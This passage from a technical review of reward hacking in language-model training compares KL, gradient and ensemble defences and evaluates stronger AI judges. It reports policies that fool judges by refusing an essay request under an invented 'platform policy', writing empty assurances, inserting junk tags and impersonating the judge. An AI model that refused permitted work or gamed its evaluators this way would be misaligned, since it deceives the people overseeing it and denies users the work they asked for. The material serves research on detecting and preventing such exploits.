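| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
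| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, $\beta = 0.05$ with one pass, the methods did about equally well. A poor choice of settings does much less damage with the chi-squared method, although its performance also declined after four passes at the higher $\beta$.

The theorem behind this method assumes that preference labels reflect true quality, apart from random noise. When the labels come from an AI judge, it therefore protects against errors in fitting the labels but not against the judge's own errors.

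### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues propose a penalty that doesn't measure distance from the reference model. If $J$ is the policy's average proxy reward, they maximise

$$J - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$$

where $\nabla J$ is the gradient of $J$ with respect to the policy's parameters and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. A large gradient means that a slight change in the parameters would change the reward a great deal. The penalty favours flat optima, where slight changes make little difference.

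The argument for preferring flat optima starts from the idea that if small changes to the parameters barely affect the reward, small changes to the policy's responses should barely affect it either. Near-identical responses should also have similar true quality, so if a proxy gives them very different scores, at least one of the scores must be wrong. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer a much higher score when the policy adds some stray brackets. Such an exploit is a narrow peak in the proxy reward, and the penalty steers training away from it.

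The formal proof assumes that responses are points in a continuous space, but text is discrete. It also doesn't cover errors that extend over a broad, flat region. A judge that rewards self-praise in almost any wording might create a region like that. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their penalty could make reward hacking worse in such a case, though they didn't observe this.

They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, with two kinds of reward. One was a rule-based check of the final answer. The other was a correctness score from 1 to 5 from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which was given the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

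| Reward | Policy size | Untrained | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| AI judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| AI judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, policies learned to get undeservedly high scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger policy ended up far worse than the untrained model. The KL penalty prevented that collapse but lowered the smaller policy's accuracy when the reward was rule-based, which fits with developers dropping the penalty mainly for rule-based rewards. The gradient penalty did best in all four cases. It reduced the damage from the judge's errors but didn't eliminate it, as policies trained with the judge still fell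 8 to 15 points short of those trained with the rule-based reward.

The gradient also grew when reward hacking began, so a developer could monitor it as a warning sign without any labels. The penalty adds little computation. On a harder set of maths problems, it raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

A related technique keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. In theory, the best policy after $i$ resets is the same as with a single penalty of strength $\beta/i$, but in practice resets did better than any fixed strength. They raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate on Reddit summaries from 62% to 78%, as judged by a larger reward model used as the gold standard. Policies trained with resets could have a higher gold reward at the same KL divergence from the original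 model, so distance alone didn't determine quality. Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient shrank late in each round, and suggest that resets work by leading to flatter optima. Resets made no difference for the larger of two Qwen models, where win rates were already above 80%.

### Clipping, shaping and length penalties

Another approach is to clip the reward at a maximum, so that all responses scoring above it get the same reward. This prevents the unlimited gains in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, but they didn't measure its effect in training. In the three-answer example, a maximum of 0.62 would remove C's small advantage over A, and even very hard optimisation would then give an average quality of 0.88 instead of 0.40. A maximum of 0.63 would leave C slightly ahead and so wouldn't help, while one of 0.48 would give all three answers the same reward. Choosing the right maximum therefore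 requires knowing where the proxy goes wrong. Clipping can also discard real information, as when a stock-trading agent no longer has an incentive to avoid very large losses.

Reward shaping adds terms to the reward to encourage useful behaviour, but the policy can over-optimise these terms too. In the GSM8K experiment, the rule-based reward gave points for putting the answer in the required format. Without a penalty, the smaller policy concentrated on these easy points and reached 52% accuracy. With the gradient penalty, it followed the format slightly less well but reached 56% accuracy.

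A length penalty subtracts reward for longer responses, to counter a proxy that favours them. Rafailov and colleagues added one to DPO and plotted win rates against KL divergence. The penalty changed the win rate at a given divergence, but win rates still rose and then fell as divergence increased, and this pattern may have become worse. A length penalty removes the reward for only one spurious feature, and it can penalise answers that need to be long. *RLAR* (2026) trained a reasoning model without a length penalty because length wasn't consistently associated with better or worse performance.

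### Choosing the strength without a gold reward

A penalty on distance uses only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give each response, and neither contains any information about quality. Suppose that the reference model solves a problem correctly in 1% of responses and merely claims to have solved it in another 1%. A policy that always solves the problem is 4.6 nats from the reference model, and so is a policy that always merely claims to have solved it. Any penalty strong enough to prevent the false claims therefore also prevents the correct solutions, unless the proxy gives correct solutions a higher reward.

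The right penalty strength therefore depends on how far the proxy can be trusted, which can't be learned from the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues' theory suggests multiplying $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ by $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the proxy's correlation with human ratings. This multiplier is 0.8 standard deviations of proxy reward if the correlation is 0.6, and about 0.3 if it is 0.95. A developer could estimate the correlation by having people rate some of the reference model's responses. About 400 ratings would be enough to measure a correlation of 0.6 to within roughly 0.06. The chi-squared divergence is harder to estimate, because a few responses with very large probability ratios can dominate the average.

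In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) treat the correlation between the proxy and the true reward as an assumption that the developer chooses. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward consistent with that assumption. A lower assumed correlation makes training more cautious. Their analysis also shows that a correlation measured on the reference model's responses does not constrain responses that the reference model never gives, so the proxy could rate those highly even if they were arbitrarily bad.

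The amount of preference data gives another possible limit on KL divergence. Under Aouad and colleagues' scaling law, 300,000 comparisons can support a divergence of about 8.7 nats if 1% of responses suit a given prompt. However, this limit assumes that the only errors in the labels are random. In the three-answer example, always giving the bad answer takes a divergence of only 3.9 nats, so a policy could exploit that judge completely while staying well within the limit.

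Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the best $\beta$ for their method from data. They offer a default proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, but it has a weaker guarantee.

In practice, researchers usually try several strengths and keep the one that scores best on a quality measure. In the instruction-following experiments, Ackermann and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano both to label the preferences and to score the trained models. This tests fitting error fairly, but a strength chosen this way can't correct for GPT-4.1 nano's own mistakes. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* instead evaluated its policy on unseen prompts with a separate reward model and with Gemini 3 Pro as a held-out judge. This can expose exploits that work only on the training reward, but not mistakes that all the models share.

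## Do several reward models or judges protect better than one?

A policy can exploit any response that its reward model overrates. If a second reward model makes different mistakes, it will probably give that response a lower score. Developers therefore sometimes use an ensemble, a group of reward models or judges whose scores they combine into one reward. How much this helps depends mostly on whether the members make the same mistakes.

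### Ways of combining the scores

The simplest rule takes the mean of the members' scores. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest one. A third rule starts from the mean and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$\bar r - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(r_j - \bar r)^2$$

Here $J$ is the number of members, $r_j$ is the score from member $j$, $\bar r$ is their mean and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

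Suppose five reward models give a sound answer scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. Four of them score an exploit at 0.5, but the fifth has a flaw and scores it at 2.0.

| Rule | Sound answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Worst case | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Mean minus disagreement penalty ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Only the mean prefers the exploit. If all five models had the flaw and gave the exploit 2.0, it would win under every rule.

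Worst-case scoring also requires the reward models to score on the same scale. Since Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between scores, one model may score every response to a prompt much lower than the others do. Its score would then always be the lowest, and the other four models would have no effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* with a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero.

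Weight averaging combines the reward models themselves instead of their scores. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained model and average their parameters into one. This relies on an earlier observation that models fine-tuned from the same starting point can usually be averaged without losing accuracy. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. On a summarisation task, Ramé and colleagues report that a policy trained with the averaged model had a 79.4% win rate against a policy trained with a single reward model.

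### The first experiments

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles as a defence against over-optimisation in language models. It used Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. This model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same labels and differing only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

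Under best-of-n, the researchers saw no over-optimisation with worst-case scoring or the disagreement penalty, even at 12,500 samples per prompt. They did see it with the mean score when the labels were noisy. With 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles achieved a final gold reward about 30% higher than the average for single reward models without label noise, and about 75% higher with it.

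Reinforcement learning was harder to protect. Worst-case scoring and the disagreement penalty reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only with an added KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, and that also lowered the gold reward considerably.

The difference probably arises because the methods can move the policy by different amounts. Best-of-n only selects from the reference model's responses, so with 12,500 samples it can make any response at most 12,500 times as likely. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Without a KL penalty, it can keep moving the policy until it produces responses that all five members overrate, and worst-case scoring doesn't protect against those. A small penalty keeps the policy close enough to the reference model that at least one member is still likely to give a bad response a low score.

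The members' disagreement supports this account. With noisy labels, the variance between their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean score, but only about 20% when it trained with the disagreement penalty. Training on the mean had led the policy towards responses that some members scored much higher than others.

Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth usually made little difference. Ensembling also added to the gains from larger reward models and more data.

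### Why different pretraining helps

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare five-member ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with five-member ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning.

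All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons. On Reddit summaries, for example, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

The gold standard was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human labels. When the researchers applied best-of-n to summaries with the largest reward models, this gold model preferred the selected summary to the starting policy's in the following share of cases:

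| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

In reinforcement learning, single reward models often led to over-optimisation, as did many of the ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model. When the members had different pretraining seeds, the gold reward fell only for ensembles of the smallest models. Eisenstein and colleagues also had PaLM 2, a general model that hadn't seen the preference labels, compare the responses. It detected more over-optimisation than the larger T5 model did, probably because the T5 model had learned some of the same errors from the same labels.

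Pretraining gives a reward model most of the features that fine-tuning then uses to predict preferences, so reward models that start from the same features tend to extrapolate in the same way to unfamiliar responses. In the experiment, when one reward model picked the best of several responses, others fine-tuned from the same pretrained model also gave its choice a high score, while those with different pretraining scored it much lower. Using larger models didn't close this gap.

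The two studies also disagree about worst-case scoring, which Eisenstein and colleagues found worse than the other rules overall. Taking the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, although cautious rules did slightly better on summaries with the smaller reward models. Coste and colleagues used much smaller reward models and noisy synthetic labels, so each of their models probably made more mistakes that the others didn't share, which worst-case scoring could catch.

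Eisenstein and colleagues manually identified five ways in which even the more diverse ensembles failed. An assistant trained to be helpful began to write about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much more text from the original post. News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensembles rewarded these changes, so no rule for combining their scores could have prevented them.

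The human labels showed no sign of favouring lists, so the preference for them looks like a fitting error that all five members made independently. The labels did slightly favour longer summaries, but training greatly exaggerated that preference.

### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate reward models need about five times the memory and computing power of one. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) instead uses one reward model with three scoring layers, or heads. All three heads use the same internal features, and the lowest score becomes the reward. Each extra head adds only a few thousand parameters to a model with 1.3 billion.

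The researchers compared this three-headed model with a full ensemble of three reward models and with a single reward model, using a 6.7-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. Reinforcement learning over-optimised the single reward model. The three-headed model and the full ensemble reached similar gold rewards, averaged over three runs each. The three-headed model needed one pass through the preference data, while the ensemble needed three.

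This was a small test on one dataset, and the full ensemble's members all started from the same pretrained model, so it shows only that separate heads can replace this less diverse kind of ensemble. Neither separate heads nor weight averaging can use different pretraining seeds, the source of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

### How correlation limits the benefit

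Suppose that each member's score equals true quality plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the average correlation between two members' errors is $\rho$. The variance of the mean error is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

The first term comes from the $J$ members' individual variances and the second from the $J(J-1)$ covariances between them. If the members' errors are independent, the second term is zero, and averaging five members cuts the variance to a fifth of a single member's. With a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls only to $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.68$ of a single member's.

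Dividing $\sigma^2$ by this variance gives the effective number of judges, which is the number of independent judges that would do equally well:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

| Members | Variance of the mean error, $\rho = 0.6$ | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 1.66 |

The variance can't fall below 0.6 however many members the developer adds.

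A correlation of 0.6 between judges' errors is realistic. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested four reward models from three model families and found that together they were worth about 1.5 independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.55. However, the paper measured errors against another learned model, and any mistakes in that model would make the four models' errors look more correlated than they are.

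Afrin and Shihab also work out how much damage the remaining error can do when a developer uses the mean score for best-of-n with $K$ samples. The chosen response has at least as high a score as the truly best one. It can therefore be worse only by as much as its error exceeds the best response's error. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with variance $v$, the largest of $K$ errors averages at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, and the same limit applies in the other direction. The average loss in quality is therefore at most

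$$2\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

An ensemble reduces $v$, from 1 to 0.68 in the example with five members. Its limit for 10,000 samples is therefore the same as a single judge's limit for $10{,}000^{0.68}$, or about 525, samples. The ensemble allows about 19 times as much search for the same guarantee, but the limit still grows with more search because $\log K$ increases.

This result assumes that the distribution of the judges' errors stays the same throughout the search. That is reasonable when a fixed model supplies the samples, but it can fail in reinforcement learning, where the policy learns to write the kinds of responses that the judges overrate.

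### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Disagreement between the members measures only the part of the error that averaging reduces. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part with variance 0.6 and an independent part with variance 0.4. With five members, the average disagreement is $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$, while the error variance of their mean is $0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68$. If the shared part doubled, the disagreement wouldn't change.

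Afrin and Shihab prove that no other calculation from the scores can find the shared part either. Write the score from member $j$ as $r_j = q + e_j$, where $q$ is true quality and $e_j$ is the error. Now take any quantity $h$ that varies from one response to another, and define

$$q' = q + h, \qquad e_j' = e_j - h$$

Then $q' + e_j' = q + e_j = r_j$ for every member. Both descriptions produce the same scores, and therefore the same mean, minimum and disagreement. But the shared error differs between them by $h$, so we can't tell from the scores which description is true.

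For example, suppose every judge scores responses 0.5 higher when they end with a boastful line. People may actually find those responses 0.5 better, or all the judges may overrate them. The scores would be the same in both cases, so to decide which is true, a developer needs either outside evidence about quality or an assumption about how the judges' errors behave.

Outside evidence has errors of its own. If a developer compares the ensemble's mean with a single noisy measure of quality, the noise in that measure looks exactly like an error that all the members share. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two such measures, or anchors, $a_1 = q + \eta_1$ and $a_2 = q + \eta_2$. If the two anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's error, then

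$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar r - a_1,\ \bar r - a_2) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$$

because the noise in each anchor cancels out on average. The anchors should work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and an unrelated judge.

The method worked in simulation but was of little practical use on real problems. For maths questions with an answer key, 80 pairs of responses gave a margin of error of about 0.61 around a typical variance estimate of 0.017. Useful precision would have taken roughly 100,000 pairs. Open-ended tasks pose a worse problem because they have no answer key to use as an anchor. When the researchers used two learned models from different families as anchors, the rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.42 on maths questions and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model must be a poor measure of quality on the latter.

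### Several reward models, one judge

The same limit applies when a developer trains several reward models on labels from one AI judge, because they all learn the same judge error. If that error has a variance of 0.6 and each model adds an independent fitting error with a variance of 0.4, the correlation between the models' errors is 0.6. Averaging the models can nearly eliminate the fitting error, but it doesn't reduce the judge error.

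Worst-case scoring and disagreement penalties don't solve this problem. If the judge scores self-praise too highly, every reward model in the ensemble will probably learn to do the same, and even the lowest score will be too high. A disagreement penalty may favour self-praise over an unusual but excellent answer, because the models' scores vary less for the self-praise. In the earlier three-answer example, an ensemble of reward models that all copied the judge perfectly would still rank the bad answer C first.

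Coste and colleagues' success is evidence only about fitting error, because their design, like Gao and colleagues', leaves out a real judge's systematic mistakes. An ensemble can also miss some fitting error when all its members extrapolate in the same wrong direction, as happened with the list-writing assistant.

### Judges from different model families

A developer could instead use judges from different companies, either to label the data or to score responses directly. This would help with judge error if the judges' mistakes were unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' mistakes are related, using multiple-choice questions. For the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, it measured how often they chose the same wrong answer.

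| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree on wrong answers more often than if they guessed at random. But agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

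Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They also had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. A policy may therefore easily get high marks from any judge that makes similar mistakes, including one from another company.

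Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect of this on a panel of nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first three tasks in the table, the judges decided whether one statement follows from another or which of two explanations is more plausible, and their answers were scored against the majority answer of 100 people. In the fourth, RewardBench, they chose the better of two responses and were scored against fixed answers.

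| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the average correlation between judges from different families was 0.39, compared with about 0.44 within a family. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different families, with Claude and Gemini the most similar at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

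Some questions are ambiguous and therefore hard for every judge, which could produce such correlations without any shared bias. The prediction for independent judges accounts for this by grouping questions by how much people disagreed about them, but most of the gap remained. Even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

Human panels did better: ten people counted as 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. This comparison somewhat favours people, because the gold standard was the majority view of the same group of annotators. The panel of five judges that kept its blind spot about former states fits the same pattern.

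### Training against four evaluators

Static tests can't show whether a policy will find the errors that its judges share. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested this in training in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K maths problems. An evaluator read each solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". The evaluator didn't see the true answer, which they used only to measure accuracy.

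At first this worked as well as training with an answer key. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% with the policy itself as evaluator. When training continued well beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer many times and to write empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

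The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed late in training as before. The policy had learned to produce empty forms of reasoning that most of the evaluators rewarded.

Averaging the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities already gave each evaluator something close to a veto. If three evaluators assign "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth assigns it 1%, the combined score corresponds to a probability of about 31%, whereas averaging the probabilities themselves would give 75%. So one exploitable evaluator couldn't have caused the collapse alone. Still, all four were fairly small models, one of them was the policy, and the training objective had no KL penalty. Stronger judges with worst-case scoring and a KL penalty might have delayed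 the collapse.

Giving the evaluator a few correct answers protected accuracy better than adding three evaluators did. Rentschler and Roberts went back to using the policy as its own evaluator, but included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for some problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of problems and fell only slightly when they did it for 1%.

The logarithmic reward may help explain why so few answers were enough. Raising the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99% adds only 0.1 to the reward. If the evaluator detects that an answer is wrong and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.1%, the policy loses about 6.9 compared with a response that the evaluator fully accepts. One detected exploit can therefore outweigh about 70 successful ones. A reward between 0 and 1 would not penalise detected exploits so heavily, so 1% may not be enough for other designs.

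### When an ensemble is worth its cost

Ensembles are most useful when a developer trains reward models on few or noisy labels, because fitting error is then large and varies between members. Fine-tuning a few more copies of a reward model takes little compute compared with pretraining a larger one. Coste and colleagues' results support using four or five members with a small KL penalty. If possible, the members should start from different pretrained models. When memory is limited, training several heads on one shared model or averaging the members' weights can provide part of the benefit.

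When judges score every response during training, each added judge needs its full share of compute. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, adding a second judge removes 20% of the error variance, the next three remove another 12%, and any number beyond that can remove at most 8% more. Two or three judges from different families are therefore a sensible limit for most purposes.

It is less clear whether a developer should use a panel or only the best judge. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge beat the panel on three tasks and tied on the fourth, but identifying that judge required labelled examples. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Averaging the models' scores selected a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, while using only the model that had performed best on separate problems did so for 7.5%, a difference that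 could be due to chance. None of the more elaborate rules clearly beat averaging. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 37% of the problems, so every method failed on most of the problems where a correct answer was available.

Developers who already run an ensemble can also track its disagreement during training without running any more models. A sharp rise suggests that the policy is now producing responses that some members misjudge, and that it may be time to stop or collect new labels. Stable disagreement is much weaker evidence that training is going well, since the assistant that learned to write lists got high scores from all five of its reward models.

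## Does a better judge solve the problem?

A developer can look for one judge that is harder to exploit instead of combining several. The judge could reason before it gives a score, be a larger model, follow more detailed instructions, or be trained on examples of how policies exploit judges. Researchers have tested each change with a judge that stays fixed while the policy trains. Each can delay or reduce exploitation, but none has reliably prevented it.

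### Judges that reason before scoring

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, tested whether a judge that does this is safer to train against. Their gold standard, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to give the same scores.

Some of these judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output a score immediately. Others, with up to 8 billion, learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning, which mainly reduced malformed outputs. Like Gao and colleagues' experiments, this design measures only fitting error.

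The policies trained with non-reasoning judges all over-optimised severely, and most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained with. With larger judges, gold reward peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell with the largest. Adding a KL penalty when training with that judge didn't prevent the fall at any of the four strengths the researchers tried.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold reward from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, which looks like success. It rose slowly at first, then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

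The researchers then read outputs from the best policy, which was trained from Llama-3.1-8B. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which personal habits to change in order to succeed. The policy refused, claiming that "platform policy" forbade it to write essays. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, added a note that the refusal was correct, and made up a policy banning exactly this request. It used the same strategy throughout the more than 100 outputs the researchers inspected.

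For the essay request, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented policy as real and gave the refusal a 9. It already had instructions to give very low marks to text written to manipulate the score, and adding warnings about this particular trick didn't help.

The trick also worked on a different judge. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama policy's responses to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which placed this small model above Gemini 2.5. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, did about as well on creative writing and nearly matched OpenAI's o3 on the benchmark's harder prompts. This second policy made up extra requirements that its own response met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as part of the user's request. Policies trained from Qwen models didn't do as well on the benchmark, so the result may depend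 on the starting model.

Distilled reasoning therefore seems to have reduced fitting error enough for the policy to find gpt-oss-120b's own mistakes, which this design can't detect. It is also unclear how much the policies really improved, because the rapid rise in gold reward probably came from the deception.

### Why the accuracy test missed the difference

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 ordinary responses. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is scaled here so that 100 is perfect.

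| Judge | Agreement | Gold reward during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, distilled reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Here too, agreement on ordinary responses didn't predict which judges a policy would exploit. Over-optimisation occurred with the judge that had the highest agreement but not with the one that had the lowest. The rubrics came from gpt-oss-120b, so they gave the non-reasoning judge some of that model's criteria, but they were no substitute for that model's reasoning.

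The length of the reasoning also mattered. The researchers trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge, with reasoning that averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Policies exploited the judge with the shortest reasoning most severely. Policies trained with the middle judge were better, but on average still worse than those trained with the judge that reasoned longest.

A judge could probably match the gold scores on the 738 test responses by recognising what good answers usually look like, but this shortcut fails once a policy starts to exploit it. A judge that has learned the intermediate steps may still score that policy's responses as gpt-oss-120b would, including when gpt-oss-120b is wrong.

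Reasoning judges also require a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used as many processors to run the judge as to train the policy, for about 120 hours. Comparing responses in pairs took about six times as long as scoring them one at a time.

### Larger judges

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* tested judges of different sizes, without extra training or reasoning. It paired Qwen2.5 policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, for a total of 12 pairings. Each judge was given a GSM8K maths problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and was asked whether the solution's final answer was correct. The reward was based on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No".

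The next table shows the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, which solved 33% of test problems before this training. AUC measures the judge's initial quality as the probability that it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. The last column shows the increase in wrongly accepted solutions as a percentage of the largest possible increase, so 100% means the judge came to accept every wrong solution.

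| Judge | AUC | Solutions accepted, before and after | Accuracy after | Increase in wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 2% | 99% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 9% | 98% |
| Llama 3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 11% | 83% |
| Qwen 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 25% | 82% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 21% | 85% |
| Llama 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 30% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% | 37% |

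Within each family, policies exploited the larger judge less. Across families, size was a poor guide to how much a judge would be exploited, since the three largest judges ranged from 37% to 85%. The best judge avoided the loss of accuracy but didn't produce a clear gain. It could still miss simple mistakes. For example, it accepted a solution that correctly counted three people's drawings as 5, 8 and 28 but gave their total as 31.

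Across all 12 pairings, average test accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points at any checkpoint. When the training was repeated with an answer key as the reward, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge's reward seems to have limited that policy's improvement. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its lack of progress may come from the short training run.

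Accuracy on the training problems was misleading. In one pairing, it rose from 51% to 74% on randomly sampled answers, mostly because the policy gave its most likely answers more often. The accuracy of those most likely answers on test problems barely changed.

### The judge's quality or its distance from the policy?

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind write that exploitation "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". If so, each new generation of models would need better judges, and a judge that is safe today could become unsafe as policies get stronger.

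The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash policy on competition-style maths with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. The policy was at first slightly less accurate than the judge on these problems, but soon overtook it. It then began to insert comments that impersonated the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, these comments appeared in about 90% of its responses. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, the policy learned to exploit it faster.

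However, weakening a judge lowers its quality and widens its distance from the policy at the same time, so this experiment can't show which of the two matters. The 12 GSM8K pairings can partly separate them. The study defines the capability gap as

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

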